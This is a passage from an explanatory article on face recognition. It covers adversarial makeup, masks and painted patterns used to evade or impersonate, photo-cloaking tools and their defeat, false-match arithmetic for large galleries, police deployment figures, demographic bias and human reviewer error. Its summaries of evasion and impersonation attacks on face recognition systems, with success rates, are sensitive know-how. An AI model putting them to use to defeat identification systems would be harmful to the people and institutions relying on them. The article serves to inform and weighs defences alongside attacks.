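The system reported an identification only if it recognised someone in seven out of ten consecutive frames. It identified one of the 30 people wearing the computed pattern, and at least 25 of the 30 with each of the other masks. The threshold was loose, with a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, so an overly strict threshold does not explain the result. But Zolfi and colleagues had computed the pattern on the same network they attacked.

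### From the screen to the face

Newer experiments have tested more models, with more varied results. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) computed a grey forehead patch using only the scores from an ArcFace model. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted stripes and chevrons onto 20 people, took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, and tested ten models.

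This table compares how often the software still recognised people in digital images and in real life. The figures for the painted chevrons are averages over the ten models.

| Pattern | Added digitally | Worn | Same people without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup (Guetta) | 0% | 1.2% | 47.6% |
| Fabric mask (Zolfi) | 0.4% | 5.7% | 74.8% |
| Forehead patch (Kaznacheev), on ArcFace | 19.3% | 34.5–36.6% | not reported |
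| Painted chevrons (Borsukiewicz) | 26.2% | 80.2% | 99.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the digital and worn tests often used different people and sometimes counted success differently. Still, every pattern worked less well when worn, and the painted chevrons lost by far the most effectiveness. One large network, IResNet100, recognised 11.7% of faces when the chevrons were added digitally and 95.0% when they were painted on.

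Part of the gap comes from printing and photographing the pattern. When Sharif and colleagues altered the whole face by computer, they needed to change each pixel by only 1.7 steps out of 255 on average. Printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, which would obscure it. Researchers therefore use bolder patterns for real faces and limit them to smooth shapes and colours that a printer can reproduce.

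Painting errors probably don't explain the loss for the chevrons. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues slightly varied the colours, widths and angles of their digital patterns, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, and by about four at most. They also had an image generator redraw faces without adding a pattern. The models still recognised at least 98% of those faces, so the redrawing did not cause the recognition failures in the digital test. Kang and colleagues did not make this check for their expression edits.

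A better explanation is that the real photographs were easy to match. Borsukiewicz and colleagues took all of each person's photographs on one day, under consistent light and at high quality, and set each model's threshold using unpainted photographs of the same 20 people. The paint lowered the scores, but often not below the threshold. If a pattern takes 0.25 off the score and the threshold is 0.40, a sharp photograph that would have scored 0.80 still matches at 0.55, while a poor corridor frame that would have scored 0.60 fails at 0.35. Guetta's system already missed its volunteers in more than half of frames when they wore no makeup, so the makeup didn't have to lower the scores as much to prevent a match.

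By the same reasoning, a strict threshold helps someone who wants to evade recognition. Several of the painted volunteers said Face ID would not unlock their phones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect a strict threshold was the cause, but did not test this systematically.

There is little evidence on how well these patterns work when the angle and light change. The forehead patch caused ArcFace to misidentify the wearer in 63.4% of frames indoors and 65.5% outdoors, but the wearers turned their heads by no more than 15 degrees. Kaznacheev and colleagues don't report how often the software misidentified the same ten people without the patch, so some of those errors may have had other causes.

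### Why some patterns work on other models

A pattern computed on one model can work on another if both respond to the same features of a face, which is likely when they were trained for the same task on similar photographs. But each model also has its own weaknesses, and a pattern that depends on those will fail on other models.

Zolfi and colleagues used digital masks to test whether a pattern computed on one face recognition network also works on others. A mask computed on the 100-layer ArcFace network lowered the average same-person score on that network from about 0.7 to about 0.1. With the same mask, the score was 0.17 on the 50-layer version, 0.18 on the 34-layer version and 0.28 on the 18-layer version. A mask computed on a MagFace network lowered the score to 0.07 on that network but only to 0.26 on ArcFace.

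A pattern's effect also depends on how easily the model it is used against can be fooled. FaceNet recognised no more than 15.2% of faces with any of the four chevron patterns that Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed without colour limits, whichever model they had used to compute it. TransFace, a newer network with a transformer design, recognised 85.3% of faces with one of these patterns and 36.4% with another. The second of these was computed on FaceNet, and it reduced recognition more than the pattern computed on TransFace itself, with which TransFace still recognised 46.6% of faces.

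A high success rate against a weak model may be little evidence that the pattern itself works. Kaznacheev's patch, computed against ArcFace, defeated FaceNet in 86.4% of digital comparisons. But simply pasting another person's forehead over the wearer's defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of comparisons, and ArcFace in only 5.7%.

On real faces, the three transformer networks still recognised between 90.7% and 94.4% of people wearing the best chevron pattern, while the two versions of FaceNet recognised 48.7% and 55.3%. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition, describes making an attack work on unknown commercial systems as a central challenge when the attacker can't query them first.

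### Cloaking photographs before posting them

Cloaking tools, unlike worn patterns, alter the photographs that go into a gallery. They are meant to protect people from companies that build galleries from pictures on the web. The user runs each photograph through the tool before posting it, and the tool makes changes that are meant to be hard to see. If the cloaking works, the company stores a misleading template, and a later, unaltered photograph of the user doesn't match it.

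*Fawkes* (2020) introduced the best-known of these tools. People had downloaded it more than 500,000 times by April 2021. Its developers gave services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ cloaked photographs of a person, then tested them with ordinary photographs of the same person. They reported 100% protection. *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival tool, objected that this test used a gallery of only 50 images and that the changes to photographs were often plainly visible. It also argued that a tool should keep the right person out of the first 50 candidates, since a human may review a long list.

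Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A user can't change a cloaked photograph once a company has copied it, but the company can keep the picture and try every new matcher on it for years. A cloak therefore has to work against all future models, including any that developers train to resist it.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested cloaking on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. With an older matcher, the error rate was about 8% for unprotected people and 55% to 77% for people who had cloaked all their online pictures. The researchers then ran the cloaking tools on pictures of half the celebrities and trained the matcher to give cloaked and ordinary pictures of the same person similar templates. After that, cloaked users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate program detected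 cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so cloaking could draw attention to the people who use it.

A company could also wait for a newer matcher. The 2021 version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model it targeted but failed against MagFace, which came out in March that year. LowKey still worked on MagFace but failed against a matcher that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, a general image model published in the same month as LowKey. Updating the tool didn't protect earlier pictures. When half of a user's photographs had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the error rate was only 6%, even on the model that the new version targeted. A single uncloaked photograph also removed much of the protection.

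The researchers used curated, already aligned pictures, which may have made matching easier than it would be in practice. Some newer protection is also harder to remove. *AEGIS* (2025) protects 3D models of people's heads, and its developers tested it against 49 kinds of image processing, including compression, blur and face restoration. With one version, a matcher still verified only 4.8% of the heads on average, and 15% after the most effective processing. But image processing is an easier test than a matcher trained on protected pictures.

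Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that with worn patterns, unlike with cloaked photographs, the operator has to choose a matcher first and the wearer can then adapt to it. The wearer loses that advantage once the operator has a recording, because she can't change the recording, just as she can't change a cloaked photograph the operator already has.

### Defences and what they cost

Zolfi and colleagues tested a defence against their own masks. Software digitally covered any mask a person wore with a picture of a plain blue one, and the matcher then recognised the wearer in 57.3% of frames, up from 5.72%. That is about the rate for people wearing a real blue mask, so the defence removed the effect of the pattern but not the effect of covering the face. It wouldn't work against makeup, because there is no separate object to replace.

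A broader defence is adversarial training, in which developers add pictures altered to fool the matcher to the training set, labelled with the correct names. Kilany and Mahfouz note that it takes longer than ordinary training and may not protect against other kinds of attack. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tried a new attack on several matchers trained this way, and all but one resisted it. Such training can also lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. *StyleAT* (2026) therefore trains a matcher to be accurate on unaltered pictures and to resist both visible changes, such as makeup, and changes too small to see.

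Using two matchers can avoid most of the loss of accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used MagFace first and switched to a more robust model only when MagFace's best match had a low score, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs. The combined system resisted cloaking and was at least as accurate on ordinary photographs as MagFace alone.

Other software tries to remove the pattern before matching. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes diffusion models, the kind of program behind many image generators, as effective at this. These models add noise to the picture and then rebuild it without the noise, which can also erase a faint adversarial pattern. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that cleaning every picture can make the system reject more genuine users, so some systems clean only the pictures a detector has flagged.

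Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but also causes more genuine pictures to be rejected. At the threshold Sharif and colleagues chose, the 143-person network accepted 92.01% of genuine pictures and wrongly accepted 0.4% of the others. Raising the threshold until there were no false acceptances cut the share of genuine pictures accepted to 41.42%. Even that might not have stopped the impersonation of John Malkovich, in which the network's average confidence was 0.99.

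Strict thresholds are easier to use with better matchers. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites a test of two commercial systems using custom silicone masks of eight people. The systems accepted up to 28.2% of the masks at a false match rate of one in 1,000, but rejected them at one in 10,000.

### Why impersonation is worse for innocent people

If a wanted man evades a watch list camera, the system usually raises no alert, so the police miss him and he may go on to harm someone else. Evasion can still put a stranger at the top of a candidate list, but her score may be low because the pattern was not computed to resemble her.

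Impersonation deliberately raises a chosen person's match score, so a high score, which normally makes a coincidental match unlikely, does not protect her from misidentification. Sharif and colleagues imagine an attacker who makes cameras in several distant places report the same person at once. The person reported would have to explain sightings in places she had never been.

In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) used altered images to impersonate people to Amazon's Rekognition service. They succeeded in more than 92% of attempts at a confidence threshold of 99, the setting recommended for law enforcement, using no more than 100 returned scores per target. The test used digital files, so it doesn't show that someone could do the same in front of a street camera. The attack would matter more in an investigation where the probe image came from a social media account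 or from a file that a suspect had supplied.

The attack also needs information about the target and the system. According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), follow-up studies found that "master faces" did no better on recent systems than an ordinary stranger's face. Researchers had thought a single master face might match many people.

For impersonation in person, there is currently better evidence for copying the target's face than for using a computed pattern. *UiAs* (2026) tested realistic three-dimensional masks of the device owners' faces on 12 models of phone and tablet. People wearing the masks unlocked the devices in 64% of attempts on average, ranging from 37% to 83% by model, while flat pictures failed. *Ghost Attack* (2026) instead used a reflection to blend the target's features with the attacker's face. It deceived five open face recognition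 models, with varying success, and got past three programs designed to detect masks, photographs and other fakes.

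## Why weaker images lead to false identifications

Most false identifications happen without an attacker. A system can name the wrong person simply because the camera caught a woman mid-yawn or half in shadow. This is puzzling at first, because a change of expression mostly lowers the similarity score between two pictures of the same person and barely changes the scores between pictures of different people. Blur and low resolution have much the same effect. We would therefore expect a weak image to cause a miss, where the system names nobody.

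Weak images contribute to false identifications in three ways. When a watch list camera misses more of the people on its list, wrong alerts make up a larger share of the total. Operators who notice the misses may lower the match threshold, which causes the system to match more strangers. A search without a threshold always returns a top candidate, so if a weak image pushes the right person down the rankings, that candidate is a stranger. How often a search matches a stranger also depends heavily on the size of the gallery.

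### What a larger gallery does

Suppose a system compares a probe image with N people, none of whom is the person in the picture. Each comparison has a probability equal to the false match rate (FMR) of producing a false match, and a probability of 1 − FMR of not producing one. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N avoid a false match is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is what remains:

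FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of one in a million, roughly what Apple quotes for Face ID, the formula gives:

| People in the gallery | Average false matches per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
| 18,000 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 1.6 million | 1.6 | 79.8% |
| 12 million | 12 | 99.9994% |

A match threshold that is safe for unlocking a phone would make almost every search of a national database return at least one false match. As long as the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is small, it grows in proportion to the size of the gallery, so a gallery with ten times as many people produces about ten times as many false positives.

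Large galleries therefore need far lower false match rates (FMRs). Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, calculated one from 331,201 searches for people who were not in a gallery of 12 million. Those searches involve almost four trillion comparisons. If one search in 400 returns a stranger, there are 828 false positives, or an FMR of about one in five billion.

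Real comparisons aren't independent, partly because every comparison in a search uses the same probe image. A person who resembles someone on a watch list also keeps resembling them from one search to the next, so the same person can trigger repeated false alerts. For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, ran the Corsight software on video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each, among ordinary crowds. The watch list held about 180,000 custody photographs. At a threshold of 55, roughly 4,000 walks produced seven false alerts, all from three people. The rates for each group imply that one woman caused five of the seven, on half of her walks.

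If false matches are concentrated on a few people, the formula overstates how many searches go wrong in a large gallery. In an invented example, half the population has an FMR of two in a million and the other half is never falsely matched. The average FMR is one in a million, for which the formula gives an FPIR of 80% in a gallery of 1.6 million. The true FPIR is 96% for the first half and zero for the second, or 48% overall.

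The formula can be far too optimistic when the gallery includes relatives of the person being searched for. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, set thresholds that falsely matched one pair of strangers in 10,000. At those thresholds, five of the best algorithms matched identical twins to each other in more than 99% of comparisons, and same-sex fraternal twins in 78% to 85%. A search for a woman whose identical twin is in the gallery will almost certainly return the twin, even if the gallery is tiny.

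Some apparent false positives at strict thresholds are correct matches to a person enrolled under two names. For some algorithms, a false match rate (FMR) measured on pairs of photographs also can't be converted into a false positive identification rate (FPIR). Some of these algorithms automatically lower their scores as the gallery grows, and others don't compare the search photograph with each gallery photograph separately.

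NIST measures search errors directly by running searches. In its early 2021 results, the best algorithms searched 12 million mugshots and ranked the right person first in all but about one in 1,000 searches. When NIST set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database returned a match, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in it, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 8%. According to Grother and colleagues, misses rise so steeply at strict thresholds because poor images and ageing lower some same-person scores, which then overlap with the very high scores of lookalikes and twins.

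The leading algorithms have changed since then. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, including the one against 12 million people, and in searches of border photographs against visa photographs. Because a ranking only compares vendors, an operator also needs the error rates at the threshold it will use.

### How most alerts can be wrong

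Suppose 100,000 people walk past a watch list camera, five of them are on the list, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is one in 10,000. The system then raises about ten false alerts. The number of correct alerts depends on the hit rate, which is the share of listed people that the system recognises.

| Hit rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
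| 85% | 4.25 | 10 | 70% |
| 60% | 3 | 10 | 77% |

The camera flags ten innocent people whether the images are good or bad, but with worse images it finds fewer of the wanted people, so an alert is less likely to be right. The share of wrong alerts is high mainly because so few passers-by are wanted. If 50 of them were on the list, an 85% hit rate would give 42.5 correct alerts on average, and only 19% of alerts would be wrong.

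The 85% figure is realistic for good conditions. In the Corsight test at a threshold of 55, the hit rate was 89% overall and ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. All the filming days were bright and sunny, and the testers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. The example's FPIR is also lower than official guidance requires. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, suggests keeping it below one in 1,000, which would allow up to 100 false alerts in this crowd.

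London's published figures are much better than those in the example. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment from 6 January to 16 October, nearly all with watch lists of between 17,000 and 19,000 images. They total about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts, so about 0.6% of alerts were wrong. The force lists about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, the share would be only 2.3%.

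London's results differ from the example for two reasons. The London system raised one false alert per 270,000 faces, while the example assumes one per 10,000. It also raised about 62 correct alerts per 100,000 faces, against about four in the example, because the police mostly set up the cameras at crime hotspots and many people on the list walked past. If London's false alert rate stayed the same but only five people per 100,000 were on the list, about 8% of alerts would be wrong at an 85% hit rate and 11% at 60%.

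Nobody counted the people on the list who walked past without setting off an alert, so the record can't show the hit rate.

Published "false alert rates" also differ in whether they divide false alerts by faces scanned or by total alerts. For September 2024 to September 2025, the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the force's figure of 0.0003%, or ten false alerts out of more than three million faces. The South East Londoner, a local news site, reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The rate per face is the relevant one for a passer-by's chance of being flagged by mistake, but an officer responding to an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false.

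A deployment can have a low false match rate per face and still achieve very little. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match, and no arrests came directly from face recognition.

### Lowering the threshold to recover lost matches

An operator whose camera is missing people can recover some of them by lowering the threshold, but the Corsight test shows that this also produces more false alerts. The hit rates below come from the test. The false alerts are for 100,000 passers-by and a watch list of 18,000, based on rates that the National Physical Laboratory estimated by dividing its results for the larger list by ten.

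| Threshold | Hit rate | Estimated FPIR | False alerts per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 5 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 18 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 53 |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 120 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 finds seven more of every 100 listed people but raises the number of false alerts 24-fold. In a crowd with five listed people, that means an average of about 0.35 more people found and 115 more false alerts. The exact multiple is uncertain because the figure for a threshold of 60 is based on only two false alerts.

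Suppose a dirty lens lowers every same-person score by five points but leaves strangers' scores unchanged. The operator can restore the old hit rate by lowering the threshold by five points, but more strangers will then count as matches. On this software the FPIR roughly doubles with every 3.5-point drop in the threshold, so false alerts would rise about 2.7 times.

British police forces have made a similar trade-off. They search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for suspects caught on camera. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, and the share of searches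 returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

These percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. The software's results on good photographs are better documented. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how the version in use, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, performed on mostly clear, front-facing pictures with a gallery of about 180,000.

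| Threshold | Enrolled people missed | Searches for absent people that return a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | none |

With pictures like these, a police force could use a threshold of 0.90 and find nine people in ten, with no false positives in the test. Police probe images often come from security cameras, doorbells and phones, and they probably score lower when compared with other pictures of the same person. That would help explain why the forces lost so many leads when they used a stricter setting. The National Physical Laboratory notes that operators may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

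The national database is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery. By the formula, an FPIR of 0.2% in the test would rise to roughly 19% in a database that size. The true figure is probably lower if false positives are concentrated on certain people, but it would still be far above 0.2%. The Home Office and the chiefs' council declined to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use.

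### Someone always comes first

Without a threshold, the Cognitec software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people enrolled in the gallery. But with that setting, it returns a list of strangers whenever the person isn't enrolled.

In a hypothetical set of 100 searches, the suspect is in the gallery in 40 and absent in 60. With sharp images, the software ranks the suspect first in all 40 and a stranger first in the other 60. With poor images, it ranks the suspect first in only 30, so a stranger comes first in 70. Poor images therefore add 10 false identifications, but the other 60 occur because the suspect is not in the gallery.

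Poor images also make false matches harder to spot. When the probe image is sharp, the right person usually scores far above everyone else, so a weak top score suggests that the suspect isn't in the gallery. But blur can lower the right person's score, so the suspect may be in the gallery even if the top score is weak.

### Differences by skin colour, sex and age

A false positive in a database search mainly affects the people whose photographs are in the gallery, because one of them may become a suspect, whereas on a live camera it affects the passer-by, whom an officer may stop. Both of the National Physical Laboratory's tests measured how the false positive identification rate (FPIR) differs between groups. The figures below are for galleries of about 180,000 images and thresholds low enough to produce a useful number of errors.

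| Person in the probe image | Database search (Cognitec, threshold 0.80) | Live camera (Corsight, threshold 45) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.23% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.00% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.67% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.75% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.76% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 5.02% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% | 3.23% |
| Aged 42 to 76 | 0.1% | 0.20% |

Black women had the highest rate on both systems, nearly 100 times that of white women in the database search. The gallery contained about 30,000 images from each of the six groups of men and women, so unequal group sizes don't explain this. Its age mix may explain part of the age difference, because three quarters of the images showed people aged 40 or under, and older people therefore had fewer potential lookalikes of their own age.

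NIST has found similar differences. For example, the false match rate was much higher between men from Ghana than between men from Poland. But the size of the gaps, and even which group has the higher rate, depends on the software. Black men had a far lower rate than Asian men on Cognitec but a higher one on Corsight.

Raising the threshold can replace one inequality with another. At 0.90 the Cognitec software made no false matches for any group, but it found 99.0% of Asian men, 90.5% of white men and 83.0% of Black men.

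The National Physical Laboratory considers the Corsight software equitable at a threshold of 55 with a watch list of 18,000, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because only three people had set off false alerts, and so few could reveal only a very large difference. At a threshold of 50, the differences were significant, and the expected false alert rate for Black women with the same list was one in 375, well above the College of Policing's suggested limit.

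There is a similar dispute over the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, eight of which involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. If false alerts were independent and equally likely for everyone, and half the passers-by were Black, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If a third were Black, it would happen about 0.3% of the time. The make-up of the watch list also matters, and one person may set off several alerts, so ten cases can't settle the question, though they do fit the pattern in the larger tests.

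The people police search for also affect who appears on candidate lists. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the results of searches in which the probe images matched the mix of sex and ethnicity among people arrested in England and Wales, and nobody being searched for was in the gallery. Black women make up about 1% of those arrested, but they would be the top candidate in 4% of searches without a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, only 13% of searches would return anyone, and Black women would be 9% of the top candidates. The threshold makes the list of names less balanced, but it reduces the number of Black women wrongly placed first from about four per 100 searches to about one.

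Cognitec says later versions of its software are more accurate and much less biased. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police database was using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. The government has chosen an IDEMIA algorithm to replace Cognitec's. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests says the IDEMIA algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. Police forces have already had one stricter threshold reversed, so whether they keep to those settings will matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

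### Whether benchmark scores predict accuracy in use

In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue that near-perfect benchmark results mislead the public. They say that the test images are too clean, that even a gallery of 12 million people is small compared with the hundreds of millions of internet pictures some services search, and that the faces tested don't represent the people the systems scan. The British street test, for example, included no children under 12.

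The evidence that weaker images increase errors is strongest for misses. On sunny streets, Corsight's software missed about one in nine people on its watchlist, while the best algorithms on NIST's mugshots fail to rank the right person first in about one in 1,000 searches. The software and thresholds differ, so the setting doesn't explain the whole gap. But NIST's benchmark also shows high error rates on weaker images, which a buyer who quotes only the mugshot figure leaves out. In the 2021 edition, error rates on pictures from self-service kiosks often exceeded 20%, even for the more accurate algorithms.

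Unless the software adjusts its scores, a larger database produces more false matches at the same threshold. A threshold that returns a stranger in one in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in a database of 12 million would do so in about one in 40 if the database held 300 million.

The London figures on false alerts weaken Canmetin and colleagues' argument. They cite an independent review of the Metropolitan Police's trials, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. The force's 2026 record lists 17 confirmed false alerts out of 2,880, on real streets and in all kinds of weather. The police themselves judged which alerts were wrong, but they would have had to misclassify a great many to bring the results close to those of the trials.

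The algorithms that vendors send to NIST are also prototypes, which may differ from the software a police force runs. A force could measure how often its own system misses people the way the British testers did, by adding volunteers to a test watch list and sending them past its cameras on ordinary days, including dark and rainy ones.

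## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

When police search a gallery, a person should look at the result before anyone acts on it. In guidelines quoted by Merino and colleagues, the Major Cities Chiefs Association, an organisation of police chiefs, calls this review "arguably the most important" step. The review's value depends on how well people can compare photographs of strangers, and most are surprisingly bad at it.

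### Familiar faces and strangers' faces

People easily recognise a friend in an old, blurred or badly lit photograph, but they lack this skill with strangers. *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for one face among ten others. The pictures were all full-face, well lit and taken on the same day, yet the volunteers were wrong 30% of the time. In another experiment, which Redfern and Benton (2017) describe in *Expressive Faces Confuse Identity*, volunteers had to sort 40 photographs of two people into one pile per person. Most volunteers who didn't know the faces made many more than two piles, while those who knew them made almost no mistakes.

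Someone who knows a face has seen it in many kinds of lighting and with many expressions, and has learned how it varies. Someone who doesn't know the face has only the two pictures, so they may mistake a change of camera or ten years of ageing for a difference between two people. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* describes supporting evidence from several experiments. People who were good at matching strangers' faces were also good at matching them upside down, but were not noticeably better than others at matching faces they knew. The researchers concluded that people match strangers' faces partly by comparing images, although these correlations can't prove how people do it.

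Reviewers make mistakes even when the person is present. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else.

### False matches are lookalikes

Reviewing software results is harder than checking a passport borrowed at random. A strict threshold has already removed nearly all the pairs of strangers that a person could easily tell apart, leaving those the software scored as extremely alike. People also rely on similarity when they match faces, according to *Understanding face matching*, so a pair that the software wrongly matches has a fair chance of fooling them too.

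To measure how often that happens, Edakoth and colleagues collected false matches from the four commercial algorithms they had calibrated on passport-style photographs and sorted the pairs into three levels. Pairs at the loosest level passed the threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000 but not the threshold for 1 in 10,000. Pairs at the strictest level passed at 1 in 100,000 but not at 1 in a million. From each level, they took three of the highest-scoring pairs for each algorithm.

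Next, 801 volunteers compared pairs of faces without being given any training in the task. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing two different people and three showing the same person. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. The analysis counted "I am not sure" as "different".

Overall, the volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest level and 21% at the strictest. The figures below for each algorithm and for the middle level are derived from the statistics that Edakoth and colleagues published.

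| Algorithm | Loosest level | Middle level | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

Detection fell from 91.5% to 79%, and the share of false matches that the volunteers missed more than doubled. The paper's discussion incorrectly says that detection itself fell by more than half.

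The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the true pairs, although the software had scored every true pair in the set higher than any false one.

A measure called sensitivity, or d′, combines the two results:

d′ = z(share of true pairs accepted) − z(share of false pairs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. At the loosest level, z is 0.44 for the true pairs and −1.37 for the false ones, and d′ is the difference between them, 1.81. Guessing would give a d′ of 0. The volunteers' d′ was 1.70 at the middle level and 1.24 at the strictest.

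If an agency loosened its threshold so that people could review the results better, more false matches would get past the reviewers. In 100 million comparisons between strangers, a threshold with an FMR of one in 1,000 produces 100,000 false matches, and reviewers as good as these volunteers would let through almost 9,000 of them. At one in 100,000, the software produces 1,000 false matches, and the reviewers would let through a little over 200. The strict threshold is far safer overall, but when it does wrongly match someone, reviewers are less likely to catch the error.

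These results come from favourable conditions, because every photograph was sharp, frontal and evenly lit, with a neutral expression, and nobody told the volunteers what the software had decided. The volunteers may also have been readier to answer "different" because there were three false pairs for every true one. A police gallery is far larger than this collection of about 2,000 people and contains closer lookalikes. The differences between algorithms are less certain than the overall trend, because each figure in the table depends on only three pairs, and one exceptional lookalike could change it a lot.

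### Choosing from a candidate list

A detective's search usually returns several faces, often without a similarity threshold. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on such lists from a real system. Cognitec software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and returned the eight faces it rated most similar to an applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there.

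| Group | People | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the students or the review staff, but would never have caught a fraud.

The staff who did no better than students checked an average of 60 lists a day. They had worked for the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and length of service made no difference to their accuracy. Individual passport officers scored between 20% and 85%, so an agency would gain more by testing job candidates than by waiting for its staff to improve with practice. The examiners did better because they picked the wrong person less often. When the applicant was in the list, they were much less likely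 than the other groups to pick a stranger, but just as likely to say that the applicant wasn't there.

Ageing explains part of the difficulty, since the two photographs of each adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. In an earlier round with students, accuracy was 45.1% for adults and 39.0% for children, although the children's photographs were closer together in time. But ageing can't explain why people so often picked someone from a list that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the size of the database, because the software could find lookalikes among over a million faces.

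Real lists rarely contain a fraud. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and laboratory studies suggest that people are worse at spotting things that seldom occur. Reviewers' error rates could therefore be higher at work than in the test.

### How the software's verdict sways the reviewer

A reviewer generally knows that the software has declared a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces, some with a label reading "same person" or "different people". The volunteers believed the labels were decisions made by a computer or another person, but the researchers had assigned them. In each labelled group, half the volunteers saw a given pair marked "same" and half saw it marked "different", so differences between the pairs can't explain the results.

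| Label | Different people wrongly accepted | Same person correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers could tell the faces apart about equally well with and without labels, as measured by their sensitivity, d′, but a "same person" label made them require less resemblance before agreeing. The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a human or a computer, although 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify someone said they distrusted it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers.

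Edakoth's volunteers weren't shown an algorithm's verdict. Real reviewers are, so they would probably accept more of the same false matches. We can't simply add Howard's six percentage points to the 21%, because the two studies used different pairs of faces.

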